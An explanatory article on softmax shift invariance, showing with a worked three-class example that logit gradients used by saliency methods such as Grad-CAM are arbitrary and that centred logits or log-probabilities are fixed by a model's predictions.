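# Softmax shift invariance and the arbitrariness of logit input gradients

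## Logits, softmax probabilities and input gradients

Most neural-network classifiers use the softmax function to turn raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Softmax is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the added number varies from input to input, the derivative of each logit with respect to the input changes, but the predictions do not. This is a problem for explainable AI, the field that studies why a model gave a particular output, because many of its methods use the derivative of a single logit.

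### From logits to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input to one of $K$ classes. The input is a vector $x$ of numbers, for instance the pixel intensities of a photograph, and the classes might be the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A neural network transforms $x$ through a series of layers into a vector of hidden features $h(x)$. Its last linear layer, the output head, then computes one number per class,

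$$f_i(x) = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i,$$

using a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$ that the network has learned for class $i$. The numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ are the logits. They can be negative, they can be large, and they need not add up to anything in particular.

Softmax converts them into a probability distribution:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Exponentiating the logits makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add to 1. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. John Bridle, who named the function in 1989, thought of it as a differentiable version of picking the maximum.

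Take a model small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, three classes and no hidden layers:

$$f_1 = 2x_1, \qquad f_2 = x_2, \qquad f_3 = 0$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts class 1 with moderate confidence.

Training fits a network's weights to labelled examples by lowering a loss, and for softmax classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. If $t_c$ is the target probability of class $c$, the loss on one example is

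$$L = -\sum_{c} t_c \log p_c(x).$$

The label is usually a single class $y$. Then $t_y = 1$, the other targets are 0, and the loss reduces to $-\log p_y(x)$. The loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the true class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. For the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is 1, 1.41 if it is 2 and 2.41 if it is 3.

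This loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Deep-learning libraries offer a cross-entropy function that takes logits, but it applies softmax internally and then computes the ordinary loss (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*).

### Input gradients and saliency maps

The input gradient of a scalar output $S(x)$ is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the $D$ input coordinates:

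$$\nabla_x S = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_D}\right)$$

Back-propagation computes the input gradient $\nabla_x S$ in one backward pass through the network. With the weights held fixed, this gradient gives the rate at which $S$ changes with each input, so $S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla_x S \cdot \delta$ for a small step $\delta$. Training uses the same algorithm, but holds the inputs fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the weights.

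A classifier offers several candidates for $S$. One can differentiate a logit, a probability, a log-probability or the loss, and this choice of attribution target comes before any picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, separate logit-gradients, $\nabla_x f_i$, from loss-gradients, $\nabla_x \ell_i$, where $\ell_i = -\log p_i$ is the cross-entropy loss for class $i$. In the three-class model the logit gradients can be read straight off the formulas:

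| Class | Logit | Value at (1, 1) | Probability at (1, 1) | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1$ | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | $0$ | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

These logits are linear, so their gradients are the same at every input, unlike those of a deep network, which differ from one image to the next.

Feature attribution methods score each input feature by its importance to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this map as a picture of the salient areas for a human evaluator to inspect.

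The standard gradient version comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which used a network trained on ImageNet. The paper starts with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for an image $I$. The magnitude of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters to the score. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image $I_0$, and the weights of that expansion are the derivatives of $S_c$ at $I_0$. Pixels with large derivatives need to change least to affect the score most.

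The recipe is to run the image forward through the network, pick a class, and back-propagate from that class's logit to the pixels, then take the absolute value of each derivative. For RGB images, only the largest of each pixel's three values is kept, so the result is one non-negative number per pixel. For class 1 of the three-class model, the recipe gives 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Simonyan and colleagues had some evidence that such maps can be used to locate objects. They used the pixels above the 95% quantile of each map to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the largest segment, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had full supervision. Their network was trained on image labels without object positions, so the result suggests that the gradients carry information about where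 the object is. It doesn't show why the network preferred the object's class.

### Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is one of two later methods that dominate much of the literature. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ still have a spatial layout. It averages the derivatives of the class logit $y^c$ over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that push the logit up, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

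Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defines $F$ as a function with values between 0 and 1, which in a classifier makes it a probability.

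The $F$ in the Integrated Gradients formula can be a logit. For logit 1 of the three-class model and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the attributions are $(2, 0)$, which sum to $f_1(1,1) - f_1(0,0) = 2$, as completeness requires.

### Why the logit

An early method for explaining single predictions with gradients used class probabilities rather than logits. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an explanation vector as the gradient of a class probability. With more than two classes, they differentiated the probability that the predicted label is wrong, so the vector points away from the predicted class.

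Baehrens and colleagues also described a problem with differentiating a raw score. A support vector machine's decision function has no interpretation as a probability, and with a radial kernel it tends to zero far from the training data, so its derivative points the wrong way on the outer side of a cluster. They avoided this by fitting a second, probabilistic classifier to imitate the machine's decisions and differentiating that instead.

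Simonyan and colleagues used the logit four years later, and most saliency work has followed them. Their stated reason belongs to a different technique in the same paper, in which they generated an image from scratch to represent a class. Starting from a blank image, they looked for the $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They chose the logit over the softmax probability because an optimiser can raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on class $c$ alone. They tried the probability as well and found the results "not visually prominent". When they came to saliency maps they reused $S_c$ and gave no further argument.

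The three-class model shows what concerned Simonyan and colleagues. Lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 raises the probability of class 1 from 0.665 to 0.787, while logit 1 stays at 2. An image optimised for the probability would mix evidence for class 1 with the removal of evidence for class 2. This is unwanted when visualising a class, but the weakness of the evidence for class 2 is part of why the model predicted class 1 at this particular input. Their reason for using logits is therefore a good one for class visualisation, but it carries over poorly to explanations of individual predictions.

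A second argument for explaining the logit is that probabilities saturate, flattening near 0 or 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between an output and a reference output among the inputs. The paper's example applies a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax, to $x_1 + x_2$. Both reference inputs are 0, so the reference output is 0.5. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ receives the whole difference of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output is again almost 1, but each input receives 0.25. The contribution of $x_1$ to the logit has doubled, while its contribution to the probability has halved. Shrikumar and colleagues preferred to explain the logit so that scores would stay comparable across inputs.

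A current version of the argument applies to language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for tracing a next-token prediction back to the components of a model, starts from logits partly because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model is highly confident. This argument is stronger than the one from 2013 because it applies to explanations of single predictions. But it concerns the size of a gradient, and a target whose gradient stays large could still be the wrong target.

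The logit remains the default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the target class's logit as the function to explain in multi-class problems. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) differentiate log-probabilities in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, but note that logit gradients are more common. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) re-ran experiments on explanations that contrast one class with the others in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They compare these contrastive explanations with the original method, which uses the gradient of the target logit.

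Papers and implementations vary in whether they explain the logit or the probability. In their review, Wang and colleagues use one symbol for "probability or logits". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the class probability, following the original Integrated Gradients. Lerma and Lucas found implementations of Grad-CAM that differentiate the probability, although the published method specifies the logit, so two heat maps labelled Grad-CAM may explain different quantities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which covers Grad-CAM and related methods, describes the choice as still debated.

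A logit-based method applied to the three-class model would give $(2, 0)$ for class 1, meaning that $x_1$ matters and $x_2$ does not. This correctly describes logit 1, but the model's prediction consists of the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and $x_2$ affects all of them. Does the vector $(2, 0)$ carry any information about how the model predicts?

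## Adding one function to every logit

The gradient of the class 1 logit does not by itself establish which of the two inputs matters more to the predictions. A second model can make exactly the same predictions for every $x$ and have the gradient $(0, 5)$ for class 1, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. We can build this model by adding the same function of $x$ to all three logits.

### When two sets of logits give the same probabilities

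Two vectors $u$ and $v$ of finite logits for $K$ classes give the same softmax probabilities if and only if there is a number $c$ such that $u_i = v_i + c$ for every class $i$.

One direction is a cancellation. If $u_i = v_i + c$, then

$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{v_i}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{v_j}} = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

For the converse, suppose $u$ and $v$ both give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Dividing the softmax formula for $p_i$ by the formula for $p_j$ removes the denominators and leaves $p_i / p_j = e^{u_i - u_j}$. Finite logits make every probability positive, so the logarithm exists:

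$$u_i - u_j = \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = v_i - v_j.$$

Rearranging gives $u_i - v_i = u_j - v_j$. This holds for every pair of classes, so $u_i - v_i$ is the same constant $c$ for every class.

The result also applies outside classifiers. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses the same condition for attention scores, which a transformer also passes through softmax.

Nothing in the proof ties $c$ at one input to $c$ at another. If two classifiers $f$ and $\tilde f$ agree on every probability at every input, then

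$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad g(x) = \tilde f_1(x) - f_1(x),$$

and $g$ may vary with $x$ in any way, as long as it does not vary with the class. The converse also rules out any other kind of change, because an alteration to the logits that is not a common shift must alter some probability somewhere.

### What the shift does to gradients

Differentiating gives $\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$. A constant shift has zero gradient and does nothing, but any other $g$ moves the logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret made this observation the starting point of their paper, and they proved that the loss and its gradient stay where they were. Written in terms of logits, the cross-entropy loss for class $i$ is

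$$\ell_i = -f_i + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

Adding $g$ to every logit subtracts $g$ in the first term and adds $g$ in the second, so $\ell_i$ does not change. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j,$$

and the shift contributes $-\nabla g + \sum_j p_j \nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

Lerma and Lucas derived the same cancellation for the gradient of a probability and drew attention to the case where every logit has the same derivative $A$ with respect to some input coordinate. A small change in that coordinate has no first-order effect on any probability, however large $A$ is. If every logit also has the same derivative $B$ with respect to a second coordinate, a logit saliency map will rank the two coordinates by the sizes of $A$ and $B$, although neither affects the prediction to first order.

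In the three-class model, take $g(x) = -2x_1 + 5x_2$:

| Class | Original logit | Gradient | Shifted logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1$ | (2, 0) | $5x_2$ | (0, 5) |
| 2 | $x_2$ | (0, 1) | $-2x_1 + 6x_2$ | (−2, 6) |
| 3 | $0$ | (0, 0) | $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ | (−2, 5) |

At $(1, 1)$ the shift is 3, so the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 5, 4 and 3. The probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradient of the loss for class 1 is about $(-0.670, 0.245)$ in both models, so raising $x_1$ lowers the loss and raising $x_2$ increases it. The saliency map for class 1 changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$, and each map correctly describes the class 1 logit of its own model.

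The function $-2(x_1 - 1) + 5(x_2 - 1)$ has the same gradient as $g$ but equals zero at $(1, 1)$. Adding it to every logit instead of $g$ leaves every logit and probability unchanged at that input, but still changes every logit gradient.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", but they prove only that a model's predictions do not determine its logit gradients. The logit gradients of a particular trained network might still be informative. They found it puzzling that ordinary networks give such orderly gradient maps when the predictions do not require it, and they propose an explanation that treats the logits as a density model over images.

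### How free the choice is

Any one logit can become any function at all. To turn logit $i$ into a chosen function $h$, set $g = h - f_i$.

Choosing $h = 0$ for class 1 of the three-class model gives $g = -2x_1$ and the logits $0$, $x_2 - 2x_1$ and $-2x_1$. The saliency map for class 1 is then blank at every input, although the model gives class 1 the same probability as before. For an image classifier, one could choose $h(x) = a \cdot x$, where $a$ is an unrelated picture. The gradient of the logit is then $a$ for every photograph, so its saliency map always shows that picture.

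Adding the same function to every logit leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so choosing one logit determines the rest. If logit $i$ becomes $h$, logit $j$ must become $h + f_j - f_i$. The differences between logit gradients are also unchanged. In both halves of the table above, the difference between the gradients of classes 1 and 2 is $(2, -1)$. Each centred logit, meaning a logit minus the mean of all the logits for the same input, also keeps its gradient. A common shift can therefore make the gradient map of one class zero everywhere, but it can make the maps of all classes zero at once only at inputs where every probability gradient is already zero.

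The new gradients must also be the gradients of some function. In two dimensions, for example, no smooth logit has the gradient $(-x_2, x_1)$ throughout a region, because the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function are equal. Differentiating the first component of this gradient by $x_2$ gives $-1$, while differentiating the second by $x_1$ gives $1$.

This second restriction is weak in practice because it applies to regions, not separate points. At a single input $x_0$, the linear shift $g(x) = (a - \nabla f_i(x_0)) \cdot x$ gives logit $i$ any chosen gradient $a$. For finitely many distinct inputs, one can construct such a linear function for each input, multiply it by a smooth bump that equals 1 near that input and 0 near the others, and add the results. One could therefore choose the gradient map for one class separately for each image in a test set of 50,000 distinct images. A network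 that included such a shift would be unusual, but it would give the same probabilities as the original.

### Building the shift into a network

The simplest shift uses the network's existing parts. Adding one vector $a$ to every weight vector in the output head turns $w_i$ into $w_i + a$, and so

$$\tilde f_i(x) = (w_i + a) \cdot h(x) + b_i = f_i(x) + a \cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is again the vector of hidden features. The shift is $g(x) = a \cdot h(x)$. The architecture and the number of weights stay the same. The three-class model has no hidden layers, so its features are the inputs and its weight vectors are the rows $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. Adding $(-2, 5)$ to each row produces the shifted gradients in the table.

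Changing the rows cannot produce every possible $g$. The gradient of $a \cdot h(x)$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the hidden features, and VGG19, an image classifier from 2014, has 4,096 final features but 150,528 input values. At any given image, most pixel patterns therefore cannot be produced as gradients without adding new connections.

The row shift has an especially direct effect on class activation maps, the predecessors of Grad-CAM. A class's map is the sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by the class's own weight for that feature. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows the effect of raising one feature's weight by $\delta$ in every class row. Every logit rises by $\delta$ times the feature's average activation, so the probabilities stay fixed, but every class's heat map gets brighter wherever that feature is active. Subtracting a large $\delta$ from all the weights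 turns positive contributions negative, and regions the map used to highlight disappear from it.

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) shows that heat maps have the same freedom. The paper studies HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and derivatives position by position. In a network with a linear output head and no biases, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map sum to its logit. Setpal and Liu prove that adding any matrix $M$ to the maps of all classes leaves the prediction unchanged, because it shifts every logit by the sum of the entries of $M$. The differences between any two classes' maps also stay the same. The theorem does not establish which weights would produce the new maps. In a network that averages its last feature maps before the output head, a row shift produces exactly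 those $M$ that are weighted sums of the feature maps. With many more feature maps than cells, these may well include every matrix for a single image, but the same row shift then determines $M$ for all other images.

### A modified VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the construction on a VGG19 network pretrained on ImageNet. They added a connection from the last pooling layer to the logits. If $A_{ijk}$ is the activation at position $(i, j)$ of channel $k$ in that layer, the shift is

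$$g = K \sum_k A_{00k}, \qquad K = 10.$$

The network adds the same number to all 1,000 logits. This number is ten times the activation at the top left corner of the grid, summed over all channels. The network's probabilities stay the same for every image, but each logit now depends heavily on the corner.

They then computed Grad-CAM heat maps at the last convolutional layer of the original and altered networks, once from the logit and once from the probability. For a photograph of a soccer ball on grass, the logit map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball in the original network and the top left corner in the altered one. The probability maps were identical in both networks. For the class "maze" in the same photograph, the altered network's logit map still highlighted the corner, while the other maps highlighted lines drawn on the grass. A picture of a dog gave the same result.

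The proof that predictions stay the same covers every image, but the distorted maps are demonstrated on only three pictures. Grad-CAM averages derivatives over all positions, so it should give every channel roughly the same extra weight and brighten each cell in proportion to its total activation, rather than brightening the corner alone. The clean corner pattern is therefore probably partly due to the implementation. HiResCAM does no averaging, so it would put the whole added term in the corner cell.

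Training cannot remove the added term if $K$ is fixed and the training loss $E$ depends on the logits only through the probabilities. No probability depends on $g$, so $\partial E / \partial g = 0$, and the other weights receive the same updates as in the original network. Lerma and Lucas point out that even training from scratch, from the same initial weights, would give both networks the same parameters.

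Lerma and Lucas also discuss how someone who can upload to a model repository could misuse this by replacing a network with an altered copy. A user who compared the two on any set of images would find the same outputs. They distinguish this from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that appears on the horse photographs. A heat map that highlights the watermark is then correct and exposes a fault in the model. The altered VGG19 relies on the corner no more than the original did, and the fault lies in the choice of attribution target.

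### Where the invariance fails

A binary classifier with a single sigmoid output is not shift invariant, because adding any nonzero function to its logit $f$ changes the predicted probability. That probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, so $f = \log(p/(1-p))$. The probability therefore determines both the logit and its gradient. Setpal and Liu remark that a HiResCAM map of such an output already contrasts the two classes.

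The same classifier with two softmax outputs does have the freedom. Dividing the softmax formula through by $e^{f_2}$ gives

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{f_1 - f_2}}{e^{f_1 - f_2} + 1},$$

a sigmoid applied to the difference of the logits, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, note. The predictions fix $f_1 - f_2$, while $f_1$ alone can be any function. Whether the gradient of "the logit" means anything for a two-class problem therefore depends on whether the programmer gave the network one output or two.

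Networks with many classes can also use one sigmoid per class, which is common when an image may have several labels. Each logit then has its own probability, and the argument for the binary case applies to each class. Oh and Noh use this to fix heat maps. They copy the output head of a trained softmax classifier, train the copy with a sigmoid for each class, and draw the map from the copy while the original still makes the predictions. This removes the arbitrary shift, but the map then explains the copy rather than the head that makes the predictions.

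An operation between the linear output head and softmax can break the invariance too. Let $s$ be everything the network does to the linear logits $z$ before softmax. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) state in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that the invariance holds exactly when $s(z + c\mathbf{1})$ and $s(z)$ give the same probabilities for every $z$ and $c$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Dividing the logits by a temperature and adding a fixed bias to each both satisfy this condition.

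With soft-capping, adding the same number to every logit before the cap changes the predictions. Google's Gemma 2 language model replaces each logit $l$ with $c \tanh(l/c)$, with $c = 30$ by default, to keep logits from growing too large, as *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes. The cap barely changes logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give the usual probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 30 to each logit gives 32, 31 and 30, which the cap reduces to about 23.65, 23.26 and 22.85. The gaps shrink to about 0.4, and the probabilities become 0.470, 0.319 and 0.212. A shift after the cap would still be harmless, but changing the output head can only shift the logits before the cap. Kadav and colleagues met this problem in Gemma 4 and solved it by adding the removed component back just before the cap.

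Computer arithmetic also limits the result. The proof concerns real numbers, and a computer stores only some of them. Language models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie $2^{e-7}$ apart between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, so that between 128 and 256 it can hold only whole numbers. Stollenwerk and colleagues take an example from *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on large language models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks. There are eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The exact probability of the first class is

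$$\frac{1}{1 + 10\, e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.142.$$

If rounding turns 128.5 into 128, all eleven classes tie, and the top class's probability falls to $1/11 \approx 0.091$. The logits 0.5 and ten zeros give the same distribution as the unrounded logits, and bfloat16 represents them exactly. Adding 128 to every logit in this format therefore lowers the top class's probability by about a third.

Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow. This cannot restore the difference of 0.5, which has already vanished by then, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) and *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) both note. The damage grows with the size of the shift relative to the spread of the logits.

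With more digits, the rounding error becomes negligible for numbers of ordinary size. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 128 are about 0.000015 apart. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a 64-bit test on a random output head with ten classes and 32 hidden features. Each of 100 trials added a random vector to every row and changed the basis of the hidden features. Across 1,000 hidden states, no probability changed by more than $3.43 \times 10^{-14}$.

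Kadav and colleagues compress the output heads of language models to 4-bit weights, and before compressing they subtract a multiple of the average row from every row. At full precision this subtraction doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does affect the compressed model's predictions, because differently shifted weights round differently. On Phi-4-mini with simple rounding, the KL divergence between the original and compressed predictions, which is zero when the two are identical, fell from 1.23 with no shift to 0.351 with the best shift they found.

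### Fine-tuned models and shifted inputs

Two better-known results on unreliable explanations resemble the common shift, but they work by other means and have different consequences.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned pretrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet to give misleading heat maps, by adding a penalty to the loss. In one version, the penalty was the distance between the network's heat map and a target map that highlights the border of the image. Top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across the variants, but this still means at least some images received a different label, whereas adding one function to every logit changes no labels and needs no training.

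Fine-tuning can also change explanations in ways that a common shift cannot. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned models to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both. On VGG19, this worked for about 95% of 200 test images when they trained and tested with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class score backwards through the layers. On DenseNet121, it almost never worked. A common shift cannot swap the logit gradients of two classes unless they are already equal, because a swap would reverse the sign of their difference and the shift leaves that difference unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because it changes the classifier itself between and around the training images. Heo and colleagues explain their result by arguing that two decision boundaries can classify the same data about equally well and have very different gradients.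 Switching from logits to class differences therefore removes the common shift completely, but it does not guarantee protection against a fine-tuned model.

Adding the same function to every logit leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny change to the loss itself can change its gradient a lot. Adding $\epsilon \sin(m x)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. Two models with nearly equal predictions can therefore have very different loss gradients, but if their predictions are exactly equal throughout a neighbourhood, their loss gradients are equal there too.

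Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated language models' gradients with a method that falls between exact equivalence and fine-tuning. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, they trained a separate "facade" model whose gradients were concentrated on irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of", and merged its layers into a working text classifier. The facade dominated the merged model's gradients without affecting its predictions. Like the VGG19 modification, this method leaves the original classifier in place and adds to it, but the added part has to be trained.

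Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, shifted the input data instead of the logits. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and changed the first-layer biases from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$, which cancels the shift exactly. In their experiment, two networks classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from $-1$ to 0. The raw gradients of the two networks were identical, but the attributions differed for methods that multiply the gradient by the input and for Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline.

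In the three-class model, suppose 10 is added to $x_1$ throughout the data, and logit 1 becomes $2x_1 - 20$ to compensate. Its gradient is still $(2, 0)$, but the input $(1, 1)$ becomes $(11, 1)$, so gradient times input gives 22 for $x_1$ instead of 2. Raw logit gradients therefore pass the test that Kindermans and colleagues set, but they can change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. Gradients of probabilities stay the same in both cases, because neither change alters the probabilities as a function of the underlying image.

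## What a model's predictions determine about its logits

Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change any single logit into any other function, but it doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the differences between logits. The probabilities determine those differences exactly, but not the individual logits. Whether a model's predictions also determine the gradients of the differences depends on whether the predictions are known at a single input or throughout a region around it, and whether they are known exactly, to a few decimal places, or only as labels.

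### Weights that sum to zero

Take a weighted sum of the logits at some input,

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i f_i(x).$$

The predictions determine $S$ if and only if the weights $a_i$ sum to zero.

Suppose first that the weights sum to some $A \neq 0$. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $gA$ to $S$, so setting $g = c/A$ changes $S$ by any chosen amount $c$ without changing any probability. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have any two values of $S$.

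Now suppose that the weights sum to zero. The logarithm of the softmax formula is $\log p_i = f_i - \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$. Multiply it by $a_i$ and add over the classes. The last term is the same for every class, so its total weight is $\sum_i a_i = 0$ and it drops out:

$$\sum_i a_i f_i = \sum_i a_i \log p_i.$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, which completes the proof.

In a three-class model, the single logit $f_1$ is a weighted sum of the logits with weights $(1, 0, 0)$. These weights sum to 1, so the predictions do not determine $f_1$. They do not determine the mean of the logits either, because its weights also sum to 1. The difference $f_1 - f_2$ has weights $(1, -1, 0)$, which sum to 0, so the predictions determine its value, $\log(p_1/p_2)$.

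The predictions determine any weighted sum of the logits whose weights sum to zero. Choosing $K-1$ of the weights fixes the last one, so the predictions determine $K-1$ independent numbers at each input, such as the differences between each of the first $K-1$ logits and the last. For an ImageNet classifier, that is 999 numbers out of 1,000. The remaining number is a shift shared by all the logits, so the predictions don't determine any individual logit.

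Two sets of logits that give the same probabilities differ by a single number added to every logit. The predictions therefore determine a quantity computed from the logits, whether or not it is a weighted sum, if and only if adding the same number to every logit leaves that quantity unchanged. They determine the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, but not the largest logit or the norm of the logit vector.

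Gradients follow the same rule. Differentiating the equation above gives $\sum_i a_i \nabla f_i = \sum_i a_i \nabla \log p_i$ for any fixed weights that sum to zero. The weights can also vary with the input, provided that the predictions determine them. The gradient of a probability is an example:

$$\nabla p_i = p_i \Big( \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j \Big).$$

The logit gradients in this formula have weights that add up to $p_i(1 - \sum_j p_j) = 0$.

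### Centred logits

The weights of a centred logit are $1 - 1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for each of the others, which sum to zero, so

$$f_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j f_j = \log p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j.$$

One can compute centred logits from the probabilities alone by taking their logarithms and subtracting the mean of those logarithms. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, prove that softmax is one-to-one between logit vectors that sum to zero and probability distributions with no zeros. The centring formula is the inverse of this map, and both maps are smooth. *Softmax as a Lagrangian-Legendrian Seam* (2025) gives the same inverse for three classes.

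The table applies the formula to the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, with the original logits and with the shifted logits from the previous section:

| Class | Original logit | Shifted logit | Log-probability | Centred logit | Gradient of the centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.408 | 1 | (4/3, −1/3) |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.408 | 0 | (−2/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −2.408 | −1 | (−2/3, −1/3) |

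The average logit gradient is $(2/3, 1/3)$ in the original model and $(-4/3, 16/3)$ in the shifted one. Subtracting each model's average from its logit gradients gives both models the same centred gradients, shown in the last column. The saliency map $(2, 0)$ for class 1 has a zero entry for $x_2$, but the centred gradient has a negative one, because raising $x_2$ makes class 2 more likely and class 1 less likely.

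Centring is one of several conventions. One could instead subtract the last class's logit from every logit, or subtract $\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, which turns the logits into log-probabilities. All three versions contain the same information, with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, but their gradients for class 1 differ: $(4/3, -1/3)$ with centring, $(2, 0)$ relative to class 3, and $(0.670, -0.245)$ for the log-probability. The predictions determine all three vectors, but not which one an explanation of class 1 should show.

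### What a language model's interface reveals

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights private. If their interfaces return any numbers with the text, these are usually log-probabilities of candidate next tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that centring a full list of log-probabilities gives the same result as centring the hidden logits, although the logits themselves cannot be recovered. If the three-class model were offered through such an interface, a user would see −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. The user could work out the centred logits 1, 0 and −1, but not whether the model had computed 2, 1 and 0 or 5, 4 and 3.

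Centring requires every log-probability because the mean is taken over the whole vocabulary. An interface that returns only the top few tokens still reveals the logit differences among those tokens. If the interface also divides the logits by an unknown temperature, it scales these differences by an unknown factor.

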